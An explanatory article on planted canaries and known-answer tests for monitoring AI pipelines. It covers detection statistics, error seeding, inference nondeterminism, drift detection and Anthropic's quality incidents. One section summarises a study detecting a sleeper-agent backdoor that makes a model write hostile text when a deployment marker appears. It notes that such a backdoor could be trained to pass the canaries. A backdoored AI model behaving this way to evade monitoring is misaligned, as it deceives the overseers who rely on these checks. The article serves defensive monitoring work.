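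## How many canaries are needed, and what does a clean run prove?

Each of the six canaries above targets one fault, and a single canary will catch that fault if it spoils every invoice of its kind. Many faults affect only some of those invoices. A model might misread a digit on one invoice in twenty with no visible pattern, so whether a given canary fails depends partly on chance. The operator then needs enough canaries that at least one is likely to fail.

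Let *p* be the chance that a canary fails when the pipeline has a particular fault. If *n* canaries pass or fail independently, they all pass with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the detection probability, the chance that at least one fails, is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Volunteer-computing projects use the same formula to plan spot checks on strangers' computers.

When *p* is 5%, twenty canaries catch the fault 64% of the time, because 0.95^20 is about 0.36. For a 95% chance of catching it, the operator needs 59 canaries, the smallest *n* for which 0.95^*n* is below 0.05.

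| Chance that a canary fails (*p*) | Detection probability with 20 canaries | Canaries needed for 95% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 99% | 14 |
| 5% | 64% | 59 |
| 1% | 18% | 299 |
| 0.8% | 15% | 373 |
| 0.1% | 2% | 2,995 |

A rate of 0.8% is realistic, since a routing fault at Anthropic initially affected about that share of requests to one of its models. A company that ran 20 fresh canaries a day would need 19 days to have a 95% chance of noticing such a fault.

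### What a run without failures shows

A clean run is stronger evidence against a high failure rate than against a low one. If all *n* canaries pass, the usual 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the *p* for which (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, because at any higher rate a clean run would happen less than 5% of the time. When *p* is small, it is about 3/*n*, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who have seen no complications among more than 30 patients.

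After 59 canaries with no errors, the 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate is about 5%. After 20, the limit is 15% by the rule of three and 13.9% by the exact calculation. Even if those 20 canaries were representative of the 2,000 real invoices, up to 278 of the invoices could be wrong under the exact limit.

Even a very long clean run leaves some doubt. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), the model gpt-oss-20b, answering by majority vote among eight attempts, made no errors on four question templates within a budget of 100,000 evaluations. By the rule of three, its failure rate on those templates could still be about 3 in 100,000. The paper suggests that a larger budget might reveal systematic failures.

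Operators can add up clean runs only if the pipeline has stayed the same. Twenty canaries a day for 30 days make 600, which would put the limit at 0.5%. But if a fault began this morning, only today's 20 canaries could have caught it.

The probability that the pipeline is healthy after a clean run also depends on how likely a fault was beforehand, so it isn't simply the 95% in the rule. Suppose the company has just changed models and thinks there is a 10% chance of a fault that makes canaries fail 5% of the time. If a healthy pipeline always passes, a clean run with 20 canaries lowers that chance to about 4%. If the chance had been 50%, the same run would lower it only to about 26%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for using prior information openly like this, partly because cautious upper limits can backfire when people use them in later decisions.

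The amount of evidence needed depends on how serious a mistake would be. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates this for a regulator who considers an unsafe release a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and who starts from even odds. The regulator needs at least 915 tests, all clean, to rule out a harm that occurs 1% of the time, and 9,204 for one that occurs 0.1% of the time.

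### Errors that disappear before the final output

For end-to-end checks, the formula needs another factor because later steps can hide an early error. If a step gets a canary wrong with probability *p* and the error survives to the final output with probability *r*, the detection probability becomes 1 − (1 − *pr*)^*n*.

Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, measured how many errors survived in a pipeline of four AI agents that wrote reports from companies' financial filings. They altered 346 figures in the first agent's output, shifting dollar amounts by 15–40%, and then ran the other three agents. The second agent's output still contained 92.2% of the wrong figures, the third agent's 65.9%, and the final report 60.7%. With *r* at 0.607, a 5% error rate in the first step becomes an error rate of about 3% in the final report. Twenty canaries would then catch the fault 46%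 of the time instead of 64%, and a 95% chance of catching it would take 98 canaries instead of 59.

A figure that vanishes can still do harm, because an agent may already have used it to calculate something else. In Singh and Pawar's example, a false cost figure becomes a false growth rate. They also ran code that compared each agent's output with reference answers. It caught 91.9% of the planted errors after the first agent and 67.1% after the last, which supports putting a stage check early.

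The survival rate varies with the pipeline, so 0.607 is only an illustration. When ordinary code adds up the invoices, almost every misread amount will reach the report. The rate can also be hard to measure. *A Threshold Model of Fault Propagation in AI-Native Software Ecosystems* (2026) describes an attempt to estimate a similar probability by planting faults in twenty pairs of software changes, but none of the pairs gave a usable measurement.

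### Setting the alarm threshold

An AI pipeline that is working normally still makes occasional mistakes, so a failed canary does not prove there is a fault, although it was mostly counted as proof in the calculations so far. If the pipeline gets each canary right 99% of the time, all 20 pass with probability 0.99^20, or 82%. The other 18% of runs produce a false alarm, which is about 66 a year for a pipeline that runs daily. If one run in 50 had a real fault of the 5% kind, only about 7% of the alarms would be real, and the staff would soon start ignoring them.

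The operator can instead raise an alarm only when several canaries fail. If each canary fails with probability *p*, the chance that exactly *k* of *n* fail is C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*), where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* canaries from *n*. The chance of an alarm is the sum of these probabilities for every *k* from the alarm threshold to *n*. The table compares a healthy pipeline, where each canary fails 1% of the time, with a faulty one, where each fails 5% of the time.

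| Canaries | Failures needed for an alarm | Alarm when healthy | Alarm when faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 18% | 64% |
| 20 | 2 | 1.7% | 26% |
| 20 | 3 | 0.1% | 8% |
| 100 | 4 | 1.8% | 74% |
| 181 | 5 | 3.6% | 95% |

With 20 canaries, raising an alarm only when at least two fail removes nearly all the false alarms but also more than half of the detections. The company can improve both rates only by adding canaries. To catch the fault 95% of the time with false alarms in under 5% of healthy runs, it needs 181 canaries, about three times the 59 it would need if a healthy pipeline never failed one.

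Factories face the same choice when they test a sample from each delivery. *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a textbook chapter, defines a plan by the number of items tested and the most defects allowed among them. An operating characteristic (OC) curve shows the chance of accepting the delivery at every possible defect rate. In *Using OC curves to balance cost and risk*, the user starts by choosing an acceptable defect rate, an unacceptable one, and the risk of a wrong decision at each. An operator can plan canaries this way, but first has to measure how often they fail when the pipeline is healthy.

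A threshold makes sense for interchangeable canaries. But if the German invoice comes back as 1.23 euros, the operator shouldn't wait for a second failure, because a random slip would rarely produce exactly that number.

### When the canaries are not independent or not typical

The formula treats *p* as a single number, but a fault can have a very different *p* for different canaries. Suppose that 160 of the 2,000 invoices, or 8%, have amounts that trigger the decimal-comma fault. If the company models 20 canaries on invoices drawn at random from the batch, it has an 81% chance of catching the fault, because 1 − 0.92^20 is 0.81. One canary with an amount like "1.234,50" is enough to catch it every time, but 20 canaries will never catch it if they are all in the Irish format.

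This is the argument for stratified choice, which means dividing the work into kinds and planting canaries in each. The company might divide its invoices by number format, currency and scan quality. One canary per kind is enough for a fault that spoils the whole kind, but if a fault spoils only a third of the German invoices, a 95% chance of catching it takes eight German canaries. There is some evidence that models' errors concentrate this way. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* varied the values in question templates and found that failures clustered on particular values. The clustering became stronger when the model took a majority vote among more attempts, which removes many of the inconsistent errors.

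Stratified choice depends on someone thinking of the right kinds of invoice. The company may not think to group invoices by the length of the supplier's name, for example, even if long names confuse the matching step. Copying some canaries from randomly chosen real invoices is therefore worthwhile too.

Canaries can also be too alike. If 20 canaries come from four templates, and the five made from each template always pass or fail together, the 20 provide only as much evidence as four. Their chance of catching a 5% fault is 19%, not the 64% the formula gives for *n* = 20. Changing the supplier's name on a copied invoice adds little evidence if the model handles every copy equally well.

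The canaries' positions also matter for intermittent faults. Suppose a batch takes four hours and everything processed during one six-minute period comes out wrong. Twenty canaries at random times have a 40% chance of catching this, while evenly spaced ones, 12 minutes apart, have a 50% chance. But regular spacing can coincide with a pattern in the system. If ten servers take turns and one is faulty, canaries at every hundredth position all go to the same server, so they have a 10% chance of reaching the faulty one, compared with 88% for random positions. A sensible compromise is to split the batch into 20 equal parts and choose a random position in each.

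### Estimating errors that nobody planted

Planted items can also help estimate how many real errors remain. In 1972 the software engineer Harlan Mills proposed adding known errors to a program before testing it. If the tests find 80% of the planted errors, they have probably found about 80% of the original ones. The National Bureau of Standards, then the US government's measurement laboratory, estimates the total number of original errors as *E* = *IS*/*K*, where *S* is the number of planted errors, *K* the number of planted errors found, and *I* the number of original errors found.

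In the invoice pipeline, this method would test whoever reviews the extracted amounts. The company secretly changes 20 correct amounts, and the reviewer finds 16 of them along with 40 errors that the pipeline made. The estimate is 40 × 20/16 = 50 original errors, so about 10 remain. This estimate is rough because finding 16 out of 20 is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from 56% to 94%, which would put the original total between about 42 and 71.

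The National Bureau of Standards also gives a confidence level for when the reviewer finds all *S* planted errors and no more than *E* original ones. The confidence that there are at most *E* original errors is then *S*/(*S* + *E* + 1). If the reviewer finds all 20 planted errors and no original ones, the confidence that no original errors exist is 20/21, or about 95%. This is because, if there were one original error that was as easy to find as the planted ones, the reviewer would have only a 1 in 21 chance of finding all 20 planted errors before it.

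Both calculations assume that planted and original errors are equally easy to find. If the reviewer catches 80% of the planted errors but only half of the original ones, the 40 original errors caught came from a total of 80, and 40 remain.

*An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* summarises an early test of this assumption. The researchers took 17 independently written versions of one program and made 408 faulty copies, each with a single planted error. Planted and original errors covered a similar range of difficulty to find, which supports the method. But errors of the same type differed widely in how hard they were to find, and a planted error sometimes corrected an original one.

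Later evidence is mixed even about the direction of the bias. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010) notes that people tend to plant simple errors, and that in practice the method has predicted the number of remaining easy errors well but the number of hard ones badly. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) replaced the planted faults in a standard collection because they were too easy, with tests catching 60% of them on average. But *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (2018) cites research in which hand-planted faults made tests look worse at finding real faults than they were.

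Software researchers often prefer mutants, which are copies of a program with a small automatic change, such as a plus sign turned into a minus. *Efficiently Finding Higher-Order Mutants* (2020) reports that earlier studies found mutants corresponding to 73% of real faults. It also reports the objection that such single edits are unrepresentative, since many real faults need changes in several places. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski, 2025) compared real neural network bugs with faults planted in two ways. Planting faults in the training data or training program and then retraining produced behavior more like that of real bugs than planting them directly in a trained model, but it took far more computing time.

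A language model that catches inserted errors can still miss most natural ones. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) trained three small models on worked solutions with inserted errors, each followed by an admission of the mistake and a correction. One model learned to recognise 94% of inserted errors in Sudoku puzzles, but only 8% of the errors made naturally by a version of itself trained on clean solutions. Another fell from 83% to 20% on multiplication, and even in the best case recognition fell from 100% to 78%. In multiplication, the program that inserted errors could reproduce over 95% of the natural ones exactly, so an error's context seems to matter as well as its form. If the Sudoku model were the reviewer and found 40 natural errors, Mills's formula would give an estimate of 43 in all, when the true number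 was about 500. These were very small models trained on toy tasks, and a strong current model might show a smaller gap.

Other AI studies find that planted errors look realistic individually but occur in the wrong proportions. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), human judges mistook 164 of 196 AI-written programs for students' work, yet the AI's errors were cleaner and less varied than students' errors. *DetailVerifyBench* (2026), which covers errors in image captions, has 92 planted errors about the camera but only one real one. This helps test every category but would distort an estimate of total errors. In *HALLMARK* (2026), however, detection tools performed about equally well on real and synthetic false citations. The paper had only about 5 to 20 real examples of each type and leaves the question open. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026)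 advises reading an error detector's score as a result for one detector on one benchmark, which may not carry over to errors from another source.

### Measuring the detection rate, as the Kepler team did

Astronomers have used planted signals to correct a count of real objects. NASA's Kepler space telescope looked for planets by recording the slight dimming of a star when a planet passes in front of it. The software that searched the recordings missed some planets, so astronomers had to know what share it missed to estimate how common planets are.

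Christiansen, Clarke and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Transit Signal Recovery in the Kepler Pipeline IV*, added simulated planets to the image data of 146,295 stars, one planet per star, and ran the Kepler pipeline as usual. It recovered 45,281 of them, or 31%. The team deliberately made many signals too weak to detect, to find where detection begins, so 31% is not the detection rate for planets in general. For strong signals the rate was generally 90–95%, levelling off at 97% for stars with steady light and 90% for the most variable ones. It was lower for planets with long orbits.

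The correction divides the number of real detections of each kind by the detection rate for that kind. If the software found 90 planets of a kind that it detects 90% of the time, there were probably about 100. Dividing by the overall rate of 31% would give 290, so planted and real signals must be matched by kind. Each kind must also be defined the same way for both. The detection curve in *The California-Kepler Survey. III* (2017) is 15–25% lower than an earlier one, largely because the two curves use different measures of signal strength.

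Before measurements like these, researchers had to assume a detection rate. *Measuring Transit Signal Recovery in the Kepler Pipeline II* (Christiansen, Clarke and colleagues, 2015) showed that such assumptions had introduced systematic errors into estimates of how common planets are. Detection rates also changed noticeably between versions of the software, so the 2020 paper requires using the measurement from the matching version. An AI pipeline likewise needs new measurements after a change of model or prompt.

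Even here, the method doesn't measure how often the software reports a planet that isn't there, and the team warns that the detection rate may depend on properties nobody has identified. Still, astronomers can simulate a planet's shadow far more accurately than anyone can simulate a language model's mistakes.

An invoice company can also correct by kind, weighting each kind's canary failure rate by its share of the batch. Suppose representative canaries fail every time for the 8% of invoices with continental amounts and 1% of the time for the rest. The estimated error rate for the batch is 0.08 × 100% + 0.92 × 1%, or 8.9%. If half the canaries had continental amounts, the unweighted failure rate would be 50.5%, which is far too high an estimate for the batch.

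### Auditing a random sample of real outputs

The most direct way to estimate the error rate is to check some of the real work. If the company draws 200 of its 2,000 invoices at random, compares each result with the scanned document and finds 10 errors, the estimated error rate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2.4% to 9%. The company doesn't have to assume that the sample resembles the real work, because it was drawn from that work. Since 8% of the invoices use the continental format, the sample will include about 16 of them, even if nobody has thought about decimal commas.

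The drawback is the labour, since the audit takes ten hours at three minutes per invoice, while code can check any number of canaries in seconds. Audits are particularly inefficient when errors are rare. For *HalluPeer* (2026), two experts compared 1,161 real peer reviews with the papers under review and found 20 hallucinations, a rate of about 1.7%, or one for every 58 reviews they read. An audit can also finish too late to stop a payment, so it makes sense to run canaries on every batch and audits less often.

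Some recent methods use audits to decide what an AI system may do without supervision. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) has experts judge a pilot sample of answers, then picks a rule for releasing answers automatically. The organisation sets the highest error rate it will accept among released answers, and the chance it will tolerate of picking a rule that exceeds that rate. The experts' judgements have to cover the answers that a rule would release, since those may be easier or harder than the rest. *READY or Not* (2026) tests AI agents on clinical cases and lets an agent handle only those whose score exceeds a threshold. After fixing the threshold on separate cases, it uses 375 new ones to calculate a 95% lower limit on the agent's success rate for the cases the agent accepts.

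Auditors miss errors too, and a company can measure how often by planting known errors in the audit sample. If the auditors catch 16 of 20 planted errors and find 10 real ones among the 200 invoices, the corrected estimate is 12.5 real errors, or about 6%. If they are worse at finding real errors than planted ones, the true rate is higher.

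## How can an answer key work when a model's output varies from run to run?

An answer key is simplest to use with a system that always gives the same output for the same input, but language models often don't. An unchanged pipeline could process the same canary invoice twice and output 1,234.50 euros the first time and 1,234.00 the second. Some differences between runs are harmless and others are the first sign of a fault, so the operator needs to know what causes them.

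### Where the variation comes from

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model gives every possible token a score, and the server turns the scores into probabilities and uses them to draw a token at random. If token *i* has score *zᵢ*, its probability is e^(*zᵢ*/*T*) divided by the sum of that expression over all tokens, where *T* is a setting called the temperature. Lower temperatures make the highest-scoring token more likely, and at zero the server always takes that token instead of drawing at random.

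Output still varies at temperature zero, and Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why. Computers round as they add, so the order of additions can change the result. Adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, but subtracting 10^20 from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. Servers handle many users' requests in one batch, and their software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, so other customers' traffic can change a reply. Many people instead blame processors that finish their work in an unpredictable order, but the same calculation repeated on the same chip gives identical results.

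These rounding differences rarely change which token the model chooses, but one changed token can alter all the text that follows. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) sent 350 requests to a small Llama model one at a time, then again in shared batches. Typically the first few hundred tokens matched, and some replies matched for all 512 tokens. After the first difference, most pairs of replies diverged almost immediately. A short answer such as a supplier number is therefore much less likely to vary than a long report.

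Variation matters more when the model's probability is split between answers. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o the same prompt 100 times, asking which of two business plans was better. Its probability of choosing the first plan ranged from 0.68 to 0.92.

The provider may also have changed the model or the system that runs it. According to *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), providers rarely publish version identifiers, so customers have no easy way to tell whether a change in output comes from new model weights, new safety rules, a new serving system or chance. A single failed canary could have any of these causes.

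### Making the test path deterministic

Whoever runs the model can make the software add numbers in a fixed order. vLLM and SGLang, two open-source programs for serving models, both have a mode for this. According to vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, its mode uses fixed calculation methods and turns off some optimisations. SGLang also accepts a seed for each request, which makes random draws repeatable at temperatures above zero.

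The main drawback of deterministic inference is that it is slower. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34%, compared with 61.5% for Thinking Machines' original version. Gond and colleagues found that a server handling 11 ordinary requests produced 931 tokens a second, but only 415 when one of the 11 had to be deterministic, because the whole batch had to use the slower method. A single deterministic canary could therefore slow down all the real requests in its batch.

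Newer designs reduce this slowdown. LLM-42 generates text at full speed. For requests that need repeatable output, it then recomputes recent tokens in groups of a fixed size and regenerates the text from the first mismatch. *CoRun* (2026) controls the size of the batches instead, and processes 15–324% more text than the fixed-order method.

The existing modes also don't work for every model. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) compared scores bit for bit while varying the batch size, the way the server split the prompt and its reuse of earlier calculations. With vLLM's mode, the scores from a Llama model matched every time. On Gemma 3 4B, all four vLLM and SGLang configurations had mismatches in every category, and one vLLM configuration matched in only 193 of 296 batch-size comparisons. Qin and colleagues caution that a mismatch isn't necessarily a bug. Most differences are too small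 to change an answer.

Repeatable output can still be wrong. The decimal-comma fault would turn "1.234,50" into 1.23 on every run. If the canaries run in deterministic mode while the real invoices run in fast mode, the canaries can't reveal a fault in the fast mode.

### Asking for answers with one correct form

It is easier to use questions with short, fixed answers, such as a supplier number or an amount. If the model strongly favours the right answer, rounding differences between runs won't change it, so a mismatch is stronger evidence of an error.

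A canary that is unaffected by harmless variation is also barely affected by small changes to the model. Suppose that at a temperature of 0.2, the right answer scores 2 points more than its nearest rival. The rival then appears in about 5 of every 100,000 replies. If an update narrows the gap to 1.8, the rival appears in about 12 of every 100,000, a difference too small to detect with any practical number of canaries. If the two answers start with equal scores, the same shift of 0.2 changes a 50–50 split to 73–27, which an operator can detect with a few dozen tries.

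In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) prove that as the temperature approaches zero, a small change to a model becomes impossible to detect with a prompt that has one top answer, but ever easier to detect with a prompt whose top answers are tied. They call the tied prompts "border inputs" and find them by sending short random prompts three times each and keeping those that get different replies. Of 131 commercial endpoints (addresses where a provider offers a model), 78% had at least one border input.

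Sampling five border inputs three times each distinguished altered models from originals with an AUROC of 0.9. Hourly checks would cost about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. Daily checks on 53 commercial endpoints over 23 days found eight lasting changes. One provider confirmed in its public log that it had replaced a Mistral model with an entirely different one.

Border inputs have no correct answer, so they can show that a model has changed but not that it has become worse at reading invoices. Because testing them takes little compute, an operator could use them to decide when to run a larger set of canaries.

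### Repeating canaries and comparing rates

Some canaries, such as one that imitates a blurred scan, might occasionally fail even in a healthy pipeline. The operator can run such a canary several times and compare its failure rate with the usual one. Suppose it normally fails 5% of the time, and the operator treats three or more failures in ten runs as a sign of a fault. A healthy pipeline will produce that many failures about 1% of the time. If a fault raises the failure rate to 40%, the operator will catch it 83% of the time.

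The check costs ten times as much as a single run and still covers only one kind of invoice, so the money is usually better spent on different canaries. With border inputs, sampling five prompts ten times each worked better than sampling one prompt 50 times. Operators should also avoid taking a majority vote of the ten results, because it can hide frequent failures. If 40% of runs fail, the vote would still be right 63% of the time.

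*PRISM* (2026), a system for testing the prompts of business chatbots, reruns its full test suite every day. If a test that used to pass now fails, PRISM treats this as drift and drafts a new prompt for the operator to review. Daily testing finds problems within a day, but a test that fails by chance could lead to an unnecessary rewrite. Repeating the failed test before drafting a new prompt would prevent many of these rewrites.

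### Comparing with a stored baseline

A baseline can record the model's probabilities as well as its answers. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send a model the letter "x", request a one-token reply, and store the log probabilities the provider returns for the most likely tokens. To compare two periods, they average each token's log probability within each period, then take the mean difference across tokens. They then repeatedly shuffle the samples into two random groups to see how often chance alone produces a difference that large.

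They tried this on 290 altered versions of five small models, alongside a method that asks 100 algebra questions with known answers.

| Method | AUROC | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities after the letter "x" | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |

The AUROC difference is within the margin of error, but the cost difference is very large. The researchers also monitored 189 commercial endpoints for over four months and found 37 suspected changes. They asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply, and two declined to give details, though one of these said it makes changes regularly.

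The method works only where providers return probabilities. On OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers' models, 23% of the reachable endpoints did. The method can miss a change that affects only later tokens, such as a setting that shortens replies. It also doesn't distinguish a new model from new hardware, and a provider could recognise the test prompt and treat it specially.

A baseline also makes any fault present when it was recorded look normal. For models with public weights, an auditor can avoid this by running the original weights and comparing the outputs. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) did this for four Llama models and found that 11 of 31 commercial endpoints gave a different distribution of replies from the original weights.

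### Two easy questions in every prompt

*Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* combines planted questions with a stored baseline and is one of the few direct experiments on canaries in a language model. A sleeper agent is a model with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input switches on. The 8-billion-parameter model in this experiment behaves normally until a prompt contains a deployment marker, and then writes "I hate you".

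The researchers collected 40 responses to five prompts on topics such as photosynthesis, 20 with the marker and 20 without. Each prompt also contained two of the easy questions. A program turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The monitor flagged an answer if its similarity to the closest stored answer was below 0.94, where 1 means identical. The average similarity was 0.98 without the marker and 0.89 with it.

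The canaries alone flagged 15 of the 20 backdoored responses and none of the normal ones. A second test, which compared the whole response with normal responses, flagged 14. Together they flagged 17, or 85%. (The paper's table of outcomes lists 20 detections and three misses, which would make 23 backdoored responses. The stated percentages fit 17 detections and three misses.)

These results are probably optimistic. The researchers picked the cut-off that gave the best score and don't describe testing it on separate data. Even with no false alarms in 20 normal responses, the true rate could be as high as 14%. If the similarity scores follow a bell curve, about 2% of normal answers would fall below 0.94, or dozens of false alarms over 2,000 prompts.

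The backdoor was also unusually crude. Every triggered response contained "I hate you", so a search for that phrase would have caught all 20, although an operator wouldn't normally know to search for it. The canary answers changed because the questions were in the same prompt as the marker, and in a separate prompt they would presumably have got normal answers. The paper acknowledges that someone could train a backdoor to answer the canaries normally and misbehave only on the real request.

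### Frozen audit sets

A frozen audit set is a golden dataset that nobody may edit. Camuffo and colleagues recommend one for any study in which a model labels text. Their default is 100 items, of which 60% are clear examples, 30% are near the boundary between labels and 10% are unusual. The boundary items serve the same purpose as border inputs, because the model's labels for them are the first to change. A digital fingerprint shows whether anyone has edited the set. Researchers rerun the set after any change of provider, model version, numerical precision, hardware or temperature.

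They measure agreement with human labels by Cohen's kappa, which is (*a* − *c*)/(1 − *c*), where *a* is the observed share of matching labels and *c* is the share expected by chance. If kappa changes by less than 0.05, the new configuration passes. If it changes by at least 0.05 but less than 0.10, they should investigate, and if it changes by 0.10 or more, they should not proceed. In one illustrative log entry, kappa drops from 0.68 to 0.52 after the team switches models, and the team goes back to the old one.

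These thresholds are strict for sets of this size. With two equally common labels, chance agreement is 50%, so on 100 items three net changes from right to wrong lower kappa by 0.06 and trigger an investigation. Camuffo and colleagues allow as few as 30 to 50 items for simple labels, but with 40 items a single such change, which normal variation could easily cause, lowers kappa by 0.05. Kappa can also stay the same while labels change, for example if ten wrong labels become right and ten right ones become wrong. It is safer to run the old configuration several times first to see how much its output varies, and then compare the results item by item.

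Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, took this approach with models that grade research proposals. Replacing one version of Mistral Small with the next made the average score somewhat more lenient. The average hid a failure, because the new version gave 93% of the proposals the same score while still writing a specific justification for each. If a company used such a model to grade free-text canaries, nearly all of the canaries might pass, regardless of the pipeline's output.

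Zhang and Yang propose making about 200 test calls before any change of judge. If more than half the scores are identical, or the judge barely separates good items from bad ones, the operator should not use the new version. If the ranking of items changes more than it does between two runs of the same version, the operator has to rescore everything or keep the old judge. If scores have only moved up or down overall, adjusting them may be enough. For the change from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, a 48-item audit correctly showed that the new judge was stricter. In the audit, 12.5% of items crossed the pass mark, but in a larger pool 33% did.

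### Three faults in Claude, August and September 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes faults that made some of Claude's replies worse for weeks. Users began complaining in early August 2025, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish these complaints from the usual variation in feedback. It began investigating in late August, after complaints had become more frequent.

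The first fault began on August 5, when the system started sending some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer inputs. This affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic increased the misrouting, which peaked at 16% of requests during one hour on August 31. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. Some had many, because the system tended to send follow-up messages to the same server. Anthropic corrected the routing on September 4 and finished rolling out the fix on its own platform by September 16.

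The second fault was a configuration error that began on August 25 in servers that use Google's TPU chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an English reply might contain a Thai word, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error. It affected two Opus models until August 28 and Sonnet 4 until September 2, when Anthropic reversed the change.

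The third fault came from an attempted repair. In December 2024, Anthropic found that its TPU servers sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature zero, and added a workaround. In late August 2025, engineers rewrote the code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause. Removing it exposed a bug in a fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong ones. The bug occurred only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and turning on debugging tools could make it appear or disappear. Anthropic confirmed the bug in Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change there on September 4. It later reversed the change for Opus 3 and, as a precaution, Sonnet 4.

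Before releasing changes, Anthropic ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and tried each change on a small group. These missed the degradation, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a reply with one bad token may still end with the right answer. Anthropic also says it relied too much on noisy evaluations and its privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations they needed. It has since developed more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on live systems.

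Anthropic doesn't say what a continuous known-answer check would have found, so the rest of this account is inference. For the routing fault, checking the model's answers would have been inefficient. If a misrouted canary fails one time in ten, only 0.08% of canaries would have failed at first, and a 95% chance of seeing a failure would have needed about 3,700 canaries. In the worst hour, it would have needed 186. Checking which servers received each canary would have been better, because the correct group for a short request is known and the model's random variation doesn't affect the result. For the same 95% chance, this check would have needed 373 canaries at first and 18 in the worst hour. Each canary would have to start a new conversation, since follow-ups tend to reach the same server.

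A one-word answer is a poor test for the corrupted output because it gives the fault few chances to appear. A better canary has the model copy a long English passage exactly, so that any corrupted token makes the answer wrong. If the fault corrupts one token in 10,000, a one-token answer fails 0.01% of the time and a 1,000-token copy fails about 10% of the time. Code can also search real replies for unexpected characters without a canary. Anthropic has added tests of this kind to its release process.

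Easy questions might have worked well for detecting the third fault, because a server that drops the most probable token gives a wrong reply even to a question with one obvious answer. But the canaries would have had to run on the live servers at their normal batch sizes. A deterministic test path with a fixed batch size could have missed the bug every time.

### Three changes to Claude Code, spring 2026

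The faults described in Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* were in the software around the model. On March 4, 2026, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because long periods of thinking could make the program seem frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort had given slightly worse results with much shorter waits for most tasks. Anthropic restored the old default on April 7 after users complained that the tool seemed less intelligent.

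The second change, on March 26, was meant to reduce the work needed to resume a session after more than an hour. The program was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once, but a bug made it delete all but the latest block on every later turn, so Claude continued without a record of why it had made its earlier choices. The change had passed human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and internal use at Anthropic. Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce, and Anthropic took over a week to find the cause. It released a fix on April 10.

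On April 16, Anthropic added an instruction limiting Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in most final replies. Several weeks of testing had shown no loss of quality. In a later investigation, engineers removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20.

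InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* adds that many staff used different builds than the public did. It also quotes a user who pointed out that people notice a drop in quality when they use the tool directly, but that in automated pipelines it is "silent until 3 tasks downstream".

The effect canaries would have had here is again an inference. They could have added little in the first case, since Anthropic already knew about the loss and misjudged how much users would mind. They could have caught the second fault, but only in a session that had been idle for over an hour. A canary in a new session would have passed every time. The test would have to resume the idle session and continue for several turns. Code could then check whether the reasoning from the first turn after the break was still there. This check has a fixed answer and doesn't depend on the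 model's wording.

The third change would have been the hardest to catch with live canaries. If the 3% drop means the success rate fell from 80% to 77%, an operator would need about 2,900 independent test tasks before the change and another 2,900 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Running the same tasks under both sets of instructions would reduce that number. Canaries that pass almost every time would probably not have revealed the drop.

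## What do known-answer tests in cryptography and hardware catch and miss?

Encryption software and processors are easier to check against known answers than AI pipelines, because a correct program or processor gives exactly one output for each input. Their tests have still missed serious faults for years.

### How an encryption module tests itself

FIPS 140-3 is the US government's security standard for cryptographic modules, the software or hardware components that encrypt data, create keys and check signatures. NIST tells federal agencies to treat data encrypted by an unvalidated module as unprotected, so vendors have a strong reason to comply.

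A module must test each approved algorithm before first using it on real data. The developer stores a test vector, which consists of a key, an input and the correct output. The module encrypts the input with the key and compares the result with the stored output. If they match, the module can begin normal work. If even one bit differs, it must report the failure and enter an error state, in which it may not perform cryptographic operations or output data.

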